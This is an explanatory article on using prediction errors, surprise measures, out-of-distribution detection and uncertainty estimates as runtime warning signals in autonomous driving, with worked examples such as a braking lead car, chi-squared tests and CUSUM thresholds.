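# Prediction errors as a warning signal in autonomous driving

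## What a driving system predicts and when it is wrong

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, software and actuators that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. To choose a path, the software has to predict where other road users will be when the car arrives, since a car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres every second. A prediction error is the difference between what the system predicted for a moment and what it then observed. A large error may mean that the car's current plan is based on a mistake, or that the car is in a situation unlike those in its training data. Prediction errors could therefore serve as a signal for a runtime monitor, a component that checks the driving system during operation and raises an alarm when something seems wrong.

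### One moment of driving

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) deliver raw data, and a localisation layer combines the data with a map to determine the vehicle's own position. The perception module turns the data into a list of objects with classes, positions and speeds, such as a car 30 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 50 km/h. The trajectory predictor forecasts where each object will move over the next several seconds, usually as several possible paths with probabilities. The planner then chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and the control layer converts these into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The chain runs again on fresh data a fraction of a second later.

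Because of this repetition, prediction errors are easy to obtain. The software can store a forecast until the moment it refers to, then compare it with the next output of perception, without any human labelling. The comparison is only as good as perception. If perception misjudges the distance to the car ahead, an error appears even though the car moved as predicted. If perception misses an object in every cycle, no error appears.

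Newer systems have less distinct boundaries between modules. An end-to-end network takes in sensor data and puts out a path, or directly the steering and acceleration. Engineers train the whole network together, so a poor final manoeuvre leads to corrections in every layer. Nebot and Berrio Perez give Tesla as the best-known case: in 2024, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some end-to-end methods leave out perception and motion prediction as separate steps, while others keep them as auxiliary tasks, such as forecasting which parts of the surrounding space other objects will occupy. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded. It uses the term for systems that still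 have structure but whose parts are trained together to improve the final driving behaviour.

A network that maps pixels straight to a steering angle gives a monitor no forecast to check unless engineers add one. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a jointly trained model that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectory, but also outputs explicit objects and road elements that other software can inspect. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer does this before the car carries out the plan, whereas a prediction error is known only once the forecast can be compared with what happened.

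### What a system can predict and check

The most obvious thing a driving system predicts is how other road users will move. Because a driver may go straight or turn, the system usually needs to predict more than one path per car. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the usual ways to score a set of paths: the distance between the real path and the closest predicted one, the probability the model gave to what happened, and the share of cases in which the predicted final position was off by more than a limit such as two metres.

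A system can also predict its own future sensor data if it has a world model. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a model that compresses observations into an internal state, predicts how that state will change given the vehicle's actions, and can turn a state back into sensor data. The system can then predict the next camera image or lidar scan, and a monitor can compare the prediction with the real one without a list of object classes. Waymo (2026) has built a world model that generates camera and lidar data in response to driving inputs, but the company presents it as a simulator for training and testing, not as a way to check predictions on the road.

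The car's response to its own commands is easier to forecast, because the system issues the commands and the physics of a car is well understood. Even when every other road user moves as forecast, the car may slow less than it should under braking because of ice, worn tyres or a heavy load. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, class a change in tyre friction as a shift in the dynamics of the environment. They distinguish this from a shift in what the sensors record, such as the change from day to night.

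Lastly, a planner predicts the result of its plan. It compares possible futures and selects an action that leads to a good one, so its choice implies an outcome, such as the car being in a particular lane in three seconds with a particular amount of room ahead. Errors in the other forecasts matter here only to the extent that they affect the plan. For example, if a cyclist on the far side of a divided road moves unexpectedly, the error in the motion forecast doesn't affect the plan.

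### A lead car brakes

The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, includes a standard test of an ordinary event, in which the test car follows a vehicle that travels at constant speed and then decelerates. Suppose both cars are driving at 50 km/h, 30 metres apart, and the predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the lead car keeping its speed. Instead, the lead car brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it stops.

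After half a second, the car ahead is 0.75 metres behind its forecast position, an error that noisy perception might also produce. The error grows with the square of the time, passing a two-metre limit after about 0.8 seconds and reaching 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two. A predicted camera image would have been wrong sooner, because it would have shown the brake lights off, but the difference would cover only a few pixels. The automated car's response to its own commands shows no error so far, because it has not yet braked. Its plan is already wrong, because the plan assumed a gap of 30 metres two seconds ahead, and the gap will be 18 metres if the car carries on as it is.

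Even a standard measure of danger can be based on the mistaken forecast. Euro NCAP defines time to collision as the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. One second into the braking, the gap is 27 metres and the cars are closing at 6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4.5 seconds. If the lead car keeps braking and the car behind does nothing, they will collide in 2.3 seconds.

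A better predictor might have listed hard braking as one of its paths, with a probability of 2%. The distance from the real path to the closest forecast would then be small, but the event would still be surprising. Surprisal measures this as the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to what was then observed.

### New, uncertain, mispredicted, unsafe

Prediction error is easy to confuse with several related concepts. A situation is novel when the system has never met one of its kind. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the data used to train the system. OOD is usually the broader term. For example, thick fog can make a familiar street OOD even though the street contains nothing new. Hodge and colleagues treat novelty detection as part of OOD detection in this broad sense.

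Training data also differs from the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside its ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD but in a region that the model may not have learned. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images they used for runway detection in aircraft satisfied the ODD they had specified.

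A forecast has uncertainty before anyone knows the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a predictor trained on few horse-drawn carriages has epistemic uncertainty about how the next one will move. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. If a driver gives no sign of which way they will turn at a junction, no amount of data will show which way they will go.

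Reconstruction error, finally, is the difference between a current input and a network's re-creation of that input, and it involves no forecast. Methods that use it assume, according to Bogdoll and colleagues, that a network trained on normal data will fail to reproduce abnormal data. They show a street scene in which the network's re-creation is missing a cyclist. In their scheme, reconstruction suits unusual objects and scenes, which are visible in a single frame, while prediction suits behaviour that looks strange only over several frames. The braking car is an example of such behaviour, because each image of it looks ordinary. An earlier survey, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022), ranks such scenarios as the hardest level of anomaly to detect.

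A moment can be new, uncertain, mispredicted or unsafe, and any of these can occur without the rest. One of the rare scenes that Waymo generates with its world model shows a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. If that pedestrian walks along the pavement at an even pace, the sight is new, but a confident forecast of steady walking is correct and nobody is in danger. A moment is only uncertain when, for example, the automated car is stopped at a red light and another car waits at a familiar T-junction without indicating. The predictor gives left and right equal probability, so when the driver turns left, the forecast has allowed for it. A moment is only mispredicted when, for example, the predictor confidently expects a car in the next lane to go straight and it pulls into a petrol station instead. Such turns are common in training data, and this one poses no danger because the car leaves the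 road.

In the remaining case, a situation is unsafe even though it is familiar, certain and correctly predicted. For example, an automated car follows a lorry at 100 km/h with a gap of five metres, and the lorry holds its speed as forecast. A monitor that checks only prediction errors would not detect the danger until the lorry brakes, when it is too late. A simple rule about following distance would detect it immediately.

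Research on monitors supports some of these distinctions. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's actual errors, because models get some OOD inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. They therefore separate monitors that check the ODD from those that compare inputs with the training data and those that detect signs of failure in the model's internal states and outputs. For trajectory prediction, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) adds that errors may be small in each frame but accumulate as road users interact, which frame-by-frame OOD detection handles poorly. It also finds that prediction errors fall into a low mode in orderly traffic and a high mode in complex interactions, and that traffic routinely switches between the two. A large error that would deserve attention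 on an empty motorway may therefore be normal at a busy crossing.

### How researchers score a monitor

Most monitors output a number at each moment and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of unsafe moments that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one means little alone. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than vaguely asking for a "robust" detector.

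A monitor needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because harmless moments are so common. If it scores ten moments a second, it scores 36,000 in an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 360 alarms in an hour of uneventful driving. Many would come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate interruptions, but probably still far more than a passenger would accept.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random unsafe moment scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but a high value does not guarantee a good detection rate at the very low false-alarm rates that driving requires, and it does not account for when warnings occur.

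Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the harm. In the braking scene, an alarm at the two-metre limit comes 0.8 seconds after the lead car starts to brake and 2.5 seconds before the collision that would follow if the car behind did nothing. Many papers instead report the delay between the change and the alarm, which is easier to measure but does not show whether there is still time to act. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a monitor with full advance knowledge of how errors would look after a change had a mean delay of 8.2 time steps and an AUROC of 0.95. Without that knowledge, the delay rose to 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell to 0.895, but the false-alarm rate stayed stable because the monitor's safety guarantees depend on its model of errors before the change. If a step lasted a tenth of a second,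 a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly six metres during the extra delay.

All these figures describe the monitor, not the vehicle. Dario and colleagues use three measures that are closer to describing the vehicle: the safety the monitor adds, the hazard that remains with it in place, and the availability the system loses through rejected outputs. A monitor that stopped the car at every corner would do well on remaining hazard but badly on availability.

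### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Safety engineers have their own way of dividing up situations. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise although no part has broken, for example because perception fails to make sense of an unusual scene. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four areas into which ISO 21448 sorts the driving scenarios within an ODD:

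| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The braking lead car belongs in area 2 because test laboratories have a protocol for it. As the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, "known" here refers to what people know in advance about the scenarios that may occur in operation. It is therefore not the opposite of OOD, since a scenario on the engineers' list may be missing from the training data, and the training data may contain events that no engineer listed.

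Developers are supposed to evaluate known hazardous scenarios individually and show by statistical testing that the unknown ones pose a sufficiently low risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm would be. Prediction errors look most attractive as a signal in area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, because a monitor can compute them even if nobody anticipated the scenario. But the unknown harmless scenarios in area 4 also produce prediction errors, and any alarm raised there is false.

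The standard allows for problems that testing misses. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that it requires manufacturers to define, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. Onboard recorders can capture scenarios that triggered an emergency reaction, involved an unexpected driver takeover, or ended in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot safely continue. A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

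## How a prediction error becomes an alarm

A fixed alarm limit, such as two metres, is crude because an error of three metres is large for a car in plain view on an empty road but ordinary for a cyclist who keeps disappearing behind parked vans. A monitor can separate these cases by comparing each error with the size of error expected in that situation. Engineers have long done this with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a moving object by predicting the next measurement and then using the actual one to correct its estimate.

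### Scaling the error

In a Kalman filter the prediction error goes by the name "innovation": the measurement minus the predicted measurement. The filter also computes how widely innovations should scatter. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, gives this expected variance as the sum of the prediction's own uncertainty and the sensor's noise. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.8 metres and the sensor one of 0.6 metres, the expected variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the innovation should have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The squared scaled error is then

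d² = (observation − prediction)² / expected variance

If the filter's assumptions about motion and noise are correct and the noise is normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution. For a single measured quantity, its average is 1 and only 1% of values exceed 6.63. A chi-squared test raises an alarm when d² exceeds a threshold such as 6.63. The test doesn't require the car's true position. Checking the filter's position estimate directly requires knowing that position, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out, so engineers can do it only in simulation or with an external measuring system.

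Suppose the filter predicts that a car will be 12 metres ahead, but the sensor measures 9 metres. If the expected standard deviation of the error is 1 metre, d² is 9 and the alarm sounds. A well-calibrated filter would produce an error at least this large about three times in a thousand measurements. If the expected standard deviation is 3 metres, d² is 1 and no alarm sounds, since about a third of all errors are at least this large. The car is equally close and equally dangerous in both cases. The test measures the error relative to the expected standard deviation, so a filter that overestimates its uncertainty will rarely trigger an alarm.

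When several quantities are measured, d² takes account of the expected scatter in each direction, and the threshold rises with the number of quantities. For two quantities it is 9.21 at the 99% level. If a car's position is uncertain by 3 metres along the lane but only 0.3 metres across it, an error of 3 metres along the lane gives a d² of 1, while a sideways error of 1 metre gives 11.1 and triggers an alarm. This suits driving, where a sideways error of one metre usually matters more than an error of three metres along the lane.

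Surprisal is closely related to d². For a normal distribution it equals

surprisal = d²/2 + ½ log(2π × expected variance)

In natural logarithms, the car at 9 metres has a surprisal of 5.42 with the narrow forecast and 2.52 with the wide one. The two rules agree here, but they can disagree because the second term grows with the width of the forecast, regardless of where the car is. With a standard deviation of 10 metres, a car exactly where the filter predicted would have a surprisal of 3.22, which is higher than the 2.52 for the car three metres from its predicted position.

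### Adding up small errors

The chi-squared test judges each moment alone. If a car's brakes have weakened slightly, every error may be unremarkable while the run of them is not. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches such runs by adding up the squared scaled errors and subtracting a fixed amount at each step:

new sum = max(0, old sum + d² − 1.5)

Suppose every observation lies 1.5 standard deviations from its forecast. Each d² is then 2.25, far below the threshold of 6.63, so the chi-squared test never raises an alarm. The sum, however, rises by 0.75 at each step and crosses a threshold of 5 at the seventh, when it reaches 5.25. In normal operation, most errors are smaller than this and bring the sum back towards zero. It can't go below zero, so a long run of small errors doesn't delay a later alarm.

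*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) proves that the sum stays bounded if the subtracted amount is larger than the number of measured quantities, which equals the average of d² when nothing is wrong. If the amount is smaller, noise alone makes the sum grow, and it will eventually cross any threshold. But subtracting too much hides real problems. If we subtracted 2.5 instead of 1.5, the errors in the example would never register.

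Squaring also discards the direction of the error. A car that is always 1.5 standard deviations closer than predicted is more suspicious than one with errors of the same size in both directions, but both produce the same sum.

Another version of CUSUM replaces d² with the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is how likely the new error would be if conditions had changed, divided by how likely it would be if they had not. These logarithms are added up step by step, and the sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the errors of trajectory predictors. The method is optimal if both error distributions are known, but nobody knows in advance how errors will be distributed in an unforeseen situation.

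Guo and colleagues therefore also test a version that assumes only that errors will grow by some minimum amount. A small minimum is the better choice. In their demonstration, the true shift was 2.5. A detector designed for a shift of 1 found it, while detectors designed for shifts of 5 and 10 did not. The reason is easiest to see with normally distributed errors, where the sum rises only if the true shift is more than half the assumed one, so a detector designed for a large shift can count a moderate one as evidence that nothing is wrong.

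### Choosing the threshold

For the chi-squared test, the false-alarm rate the engineers will accept determines the threshold. The 99% threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is far too high at ten checks a second. To reduce false alarms to one an hour for each tracked car, the engineers would have to raise the threshold from 6.63 to about 17.6. An error would then have to exceed 4.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, and the car at 9 metres would no longer trigger one even with the narrow forecast.

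CUSUM has no such simple formula. Murguia and Ruths define its false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of steps between false alarms. To estimate that average, they divide the range of the sum into small intervals and calculate the chance of moving from each interval to every other. For the example above, their method gives a false alarm roughly every 50 steps, or every five seconds at ten checks a second. A threshold of 5 works for showing the arithmetic but would produce too many false alarms to be useful in a car. Raising it to about 26 would reduce false alarms to around one an hour, but the run of small errors would then take 35 steps to detect instead of seven.

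This trade-off is still worthwhile, because the delay grows fivefold while false alarms become about 700 times rarer. In the theory behind the likelihood version, the delay likewise grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by a measure of how different the two error distributions are. Guo and colleagues put this measure at about 0.2 for one predictor on recordings of Chinese city traffic that they had subtly altered. At that value, allowing one false alarm per thousand steps means a delay of about 34 steps, because even a very good detection rule is slow when the errors before and after a change look much alike.

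Some engineers add simpler safeguards. The detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) labels a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive errors above the threshold and "faulty" after a larger number. It also suspends new fault declarations when the filter's uncertainty becomes too large. This avoids pointless stops in a warehouse, but a car may need a warning precisely when uncertainty is high, so a suspended monitor should at least report that it is suspended.

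### Measuring surprise when several futures are possible

The chi-squared test assumes a single forecast with errors scattered evenly around it. If a trajectory predictor allows for a car turning either left or right, the average of the two paths runs straight into the kerb, so the distance from that average means little. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) instead measure surprise using the full probability distribution over a road user's future position. They tried their measures on two events that vehicles from Waymo, their employer, had recorded in traffic.

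The measures depend on when the system made a forecast and which moment the forecast was about. Surprisal compares the position observed now with the system's forecast of it from h seconds ago, where h is called the history window. Other measures compare two forecasts of the same future moment, one made h seconds ago and one made now. The lookahead time, z, is how far ahead that moment lies.

Surprisal, −log P(x), has two defects in this setting. It is above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs, although people report no surprise in that case. And for a continuous quantity such as position, it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A car has zero probability of being at an exact point, so its probability has to be calculated for a stretch of road, whose length is arbitrary. Shrinking that stretch from a metre to a centimetre adds about 4.6 to the surprisal of every outcome, even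 though the traffic hasn't changed.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues repair both defects with a measure they call Residual Information:

Residual Information = log( highest value of P / P(x) )

The most likely outcome now scores zero, and the size of the stretch cancels out because it affects both the numerator and the denominator. For a single normal distribution, Residual Information is d²/2, which is the chi-squared test in another form. The car at 9 metres therefore scores 4.5 with the narrow forecast and 0.5 with the wide one.

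The score has its own weakness when the predictor allows for several paths. Suppose left and right turns are equally probable, but the predictor is four times as precise about where a left-turning car will be. In one dimension, the peak for the left turn is then four times as high, so an ordinary right turn scores 1.4.

Bayesian surprise measures how much new evidence changes a forecast. If P is the old forecast for a future moment and Q the new one,

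Bayesian surprise = ∫ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ) dx

Bayesian surprise has a defect as a warning signal, because forecasts change even when nothing unexpected happens. The system can usually predict a moment more precisely as it approaches. If a forecast narrows from a standard deviation of 3 metres to 1 metre around the same centre, Bayesian surprise is 0.65, even though the car is moving as previously forecast. Bayesian surprise also rises when a driver who has been indicating finally changes lanes, even though everyone had considered that possible.

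The remedy is called Antithesis. It uses the same integral, but includes only positions x that meet two conditions:

log P(x) < the average of log P under the old forecast, and Q(x) > P(x)

The first condition selects outcomes that were unlikely under the old forecast, and the second selects those that have since become more likely. In the example of the narrowing forecast, no position meets both conditions, so Antithesis is zero. The table lists the values of all four measures in simple cases with two possible outcomes, once it is certain which one has occurred.

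| Event and its forecast probability | Surprisal | Residual Information | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car keeps its speed (98%) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Car at a T-junction turns left (50%) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Lead car brakes hard (2%) | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

All four measures react to the hard braking, so the two new ones mainly improve the signal in ordinary traffic, where a monitor spends nearly all its time. But engineers can't read a threshold for either new measure from a chi-squared table. They have to set it using recordings of normal driving, and these must be long to confirm that false alarms are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per thousand hours, they would need about three thousand hours without a false alarm.

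The time settings matter too. In their examples, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a history window of one second for surprisal and Residual Information and two seconds for the other two measures, with a lookahead of 0.2 seconds. Shorter history windows lowered the peaks of Antithesis, because the old and new forecasts had less time to diverge, and longer ones made the peaks begin earlier. The lookahead time had no consistent effect. A value of 0.2 seconds gave the highest peak for a car cutting in and the lowest for a car braking. Two events are too few to establish the best value, but the difference between them is a reason to tune the lookahead time for each use.

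### The built-in delay

A monitor can't check a forecast until the time it refers to arrives. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car covers 17.9 metres every second. If its plan depends on where another car will be in three seconds, it will drive 54 metres before it can compare that forecast with the outcome.

Very short forecasts can be checked sooner, but they are almost always right. The table below assumes that a lead car brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the system predicts constant speed. The last column shows the error divided by its expected standard deviation, assuming sensor noise of 0.3 metres and ordinary variations in acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

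| Forecast horizon | Distance driven at 40 mph | Error from hard braking | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.8 m | 0.03 m | 0.1 |
| 0.5 s | 8.9 m | 0.75 m | 2.3 |
| 1 s | 17.9 m | 3 m | 5.1 |
| 2 s | 35.8 m | 12 m | 5.9 |
| 3 s | 53.6 m | 27 m | 6.0 |

At a prediction horizon of a tenth of a second, the error caused by the braking is too small to distinguish from sensor noise, but at one second it stands out clearly. At longer horizons the error keeps growing, but so does the error that ordinary driving would produce, so the scaled error hardly increases. The best horizon depends on the assumed noise, but waiting longer generally gains little beyond some point.

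A system that makes new forecasts continuously can start checking them as soon as the lead car brakes, because it already has forecasts of the present from half a second, one second and two seconds ago. After one second of braking, the forecasts from one and two seconds ago are both wrong by 3 metres. The full delay applies to any forecast the system makes now, and to monitors that score a forecast only as a whole.

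*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) uses such a whole-forecast score for simulated robots and a real quadcopter. Its world model predicts 16 steps ahead, and the score is the average error over all 16 once they have passed. Four steps after a disturbance, only a quarter of the latest completed forecast reflects it, so the earlier steps still dilute the average. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* likewise defines the error at each step as an average over the forecast that begins there. That error can't be computed until the forecast period ends, so the length of the forecast must be added to any detection delay counted from that step.

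Comparing an old forecast with a new one can reveal a surprising action sooner than waiting to compare the old forecast with what happens. Half a second after the lead car starts to brake, it is only 0.75 metres behind its predicted position. But its speed has dropped by 3 metres per second, so a new constant-speed forecast for two seconds later differs from the old one by 6.75 metres. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give this as a reason why Antithesis can identify some surprising actions earlier. Strictly speaking, the signal is then a revised forecast, not a prediction error, because nobody has yet observed the future position. If both forecasts contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and it will only become apparent once the car's later position is observed.

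### Errors that arrive together

The thresholds above assume that each error is independent of the last, which is rarely true in traffic. If a predictor issues three-second forecasts ten times a second, one unexpected stop falls within about 30 forecasts and makes them all wrong. A CUSUM that treats these as 30 separate pieces of evidence will cross its threshold because of a single event, even one as harmless as a taxi picking up a passenger. When consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred of them estimate the average error about as precisely as five or six independent ones. Requiring several exceedances in a row also helps much less than it seems to, because one exceedance makes the next more likely.

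A filter becomes overconfident when it combines correlated sensor data as if they were independent, because it counts the same evidence twice. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that two data streams may share a map, or one may already include measurements from the other. If the true variance of the error is twice the filter's estimate, the 99% threshold produces false alarms about 7% of the time instead of 1%.

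Constant offsets have a similar effect. In an example from *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019), a half-second delay and an imperfect motion model shift the average innovation away from zero. An offset of one standard deviation would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 6%.

One response is to model the correlation between successive errors, as *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* does for errors that switch between low and high modes. The chance of switching at each step is about 15% to 32% in the highway scenes and 50% to 91% in the urban ones. The detector groups the errors into blocks of 50 and pairs each error with the one before it. It compares the pattern of pairs in each block with the pattern in normal data and adds up the differences with a CUSUM. A change in how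 often the errors switch modes can therefore trigger an alarm even if the errors are no larger than before. On three sets of recorded traffic, with artificially shifted trajectories as the anomalies, the method cut detection delay by 15% to 35% compared with the best earlier sequential method, at similar false-alarm levels.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* takes a simpler approach and changes the alarm threshold according to the current mode. This prevents many false alarms at busy crossings, but the threshold is highest in the high-error mode, where a real failure would also be likely to appear.

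### When the error adapts away

A Kalman filter corrects its estimate after every measurement. If it moves the estimate halfway towards each new observation, a car that is suddenly three metres from its predicted position produces successive errors of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 metres. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, only the first exceeds the chi-squared threshold. A good tracker should correct its errors like this, but a monitor that misses the first error, or requires three exceedances in a row, will not raise an alarm.

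The filter can also adjust the variance it expects. Gammelli and colleagues recommend that a filter increase the assumed noise of a sensor whose errors have recently been large. In their example, rain disturbs a camera while the radar works normally, so the filter relies more on the radar until the camera recovers. This adjustment can hide a problem. If the filter responds to repeated three-metre errors by raising the expected standard deviation from 1 metre to 3, d² falls from 9 to 1 and the alarm stops, even though the errors are as large as before.

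Rules based on a moving average behave similarly. Guo and colleagues compare against one method that measures how far each error is from the average error in a recent window. Once a lasting fault has filled the window, the average reflects the errors it causes, so their scores drop back towards zero.

Large errors may also disappear before they reach the monitor. Trackers commonly discard measurements too far from the prediction, because these are often false detections or belong to another object. In the example with the narrow forecast, a tracker with a 99% limit would not match the car detected at 9 metres to the one predicted at 12. It might instead record a missed detection and start tracking a "new" car, so the monitor would receive no prediction error.

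For two measured quantities, Or calculates that rejecting measurements outside a 95% limit lowers the average d² of the accepted ones from 2 to 1.685, even when the filter is perfectly calibrated. If the tracker picks the nearer of two acceptable measurements, the average falls to 0.91. In Or's simulations, a filter that tuned itself on the accepted measurements without correcting for this reduction settled on a noise variance about 20% too low. It then rejected more valid measurements than a filter with the correct value.

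The prediction error can fall because the disturbance has ended or because the model has adapted to it. When Domberg and Schildbach hit their quadcopter with a broomstick, the error rose sharply and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had regained its balance. The world model had finished training before the flight, so the error probably fell because the disturbance was over. With a model that keeps learning during operation, the same curve could also mean that the disturbance continues and the model has learned to predict it.

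A monitor can distinguish the two by keeping a fixed copy of the model for comparison and recording errors before the tracker discards any. It can also monitor how the model adapts. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that when a fault looks like a constant bias, the filter should estimate the bias as an additional quantity. If a car's filter accounts for increasing stopping distances by lowering its estimate of tyre grip, its prediction errors may stay small, so the grip estimate should trigger the alarm.

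## How out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation differ

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and uncertainty estimation both avoid the delay of prediction errors. An OOD detector compares the current input with the training data, so it can raise an alarm at the first frame that shows anything unusual. An uncertainty estimate comes with the forecast and indicates how far the outcome may be from it. Neither method uses the outcome, so neither can detect that a forecast was wrong.

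### Comparing an input with the training data

One kind of OOD detector uses a generative model, a network that learns how probable different inputs are in the training data. The detector raises an alarm when the likelihood of a new input, p(x), falls below a threshold. Surprisal is similar, but it uses the probability of an input given the last few seconds. A cyclist in the middle of the lane may be common in the training data but still surprising if the cyclist was on the pavement a second ago.

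Other detectors measure distance in a network's feature space. Before a network produces its output, it converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and similar images tend to have similar features. Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues, in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, used a network that turns each driving image into 256 features. They calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features over the training images. If a new image has features f(x), its score is

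M(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

This Mahalanobis distance has the same form as d² in the chi-squared test, but uses the average training image instead of the forecast. In their tests it correlated with the performance of a separate network that labels the pixels of street scenes. Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, suggest running such a detector alongside the driving functions and controlling the car more cautiously when a scene is new.

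The features can also come from a large general-purpose network. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images. The detector compares each patch of a camera image with patches from earlier drives that the car handled safely. It is meant to find semantic anomalies, familiar things in a combination that changes their meaning, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) mentions a real case in which a driving system mistook the full moon for a traffic light.

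The newest detectors use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a VLM once or twice a second alongside the driving software, prompted to answer "Normal" or "Anomaly". *ALOOD* (2026) brings language to lidar, using the text half of CLIP, a model that places images and descriptions in a shared feature space. A VLM learned what is normal mostly from general data, so its verdict means something different from a distance score. For example, it may label a carnival costume "Normal" even if no driving dataset contains one.

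### Estimating the uncertainty of a forecast

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. If each network predicts a mean and a variance, the variance of the combined forecast is

total variance = average of the variances + variance of the means

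The average variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five models predict that a car will be 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 metres ahead in one second, each with a variance of 1. The mean of the five predictions is 10, so their variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Adding the models' average variance of 1 gives a total variance of 1.4, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 metres.

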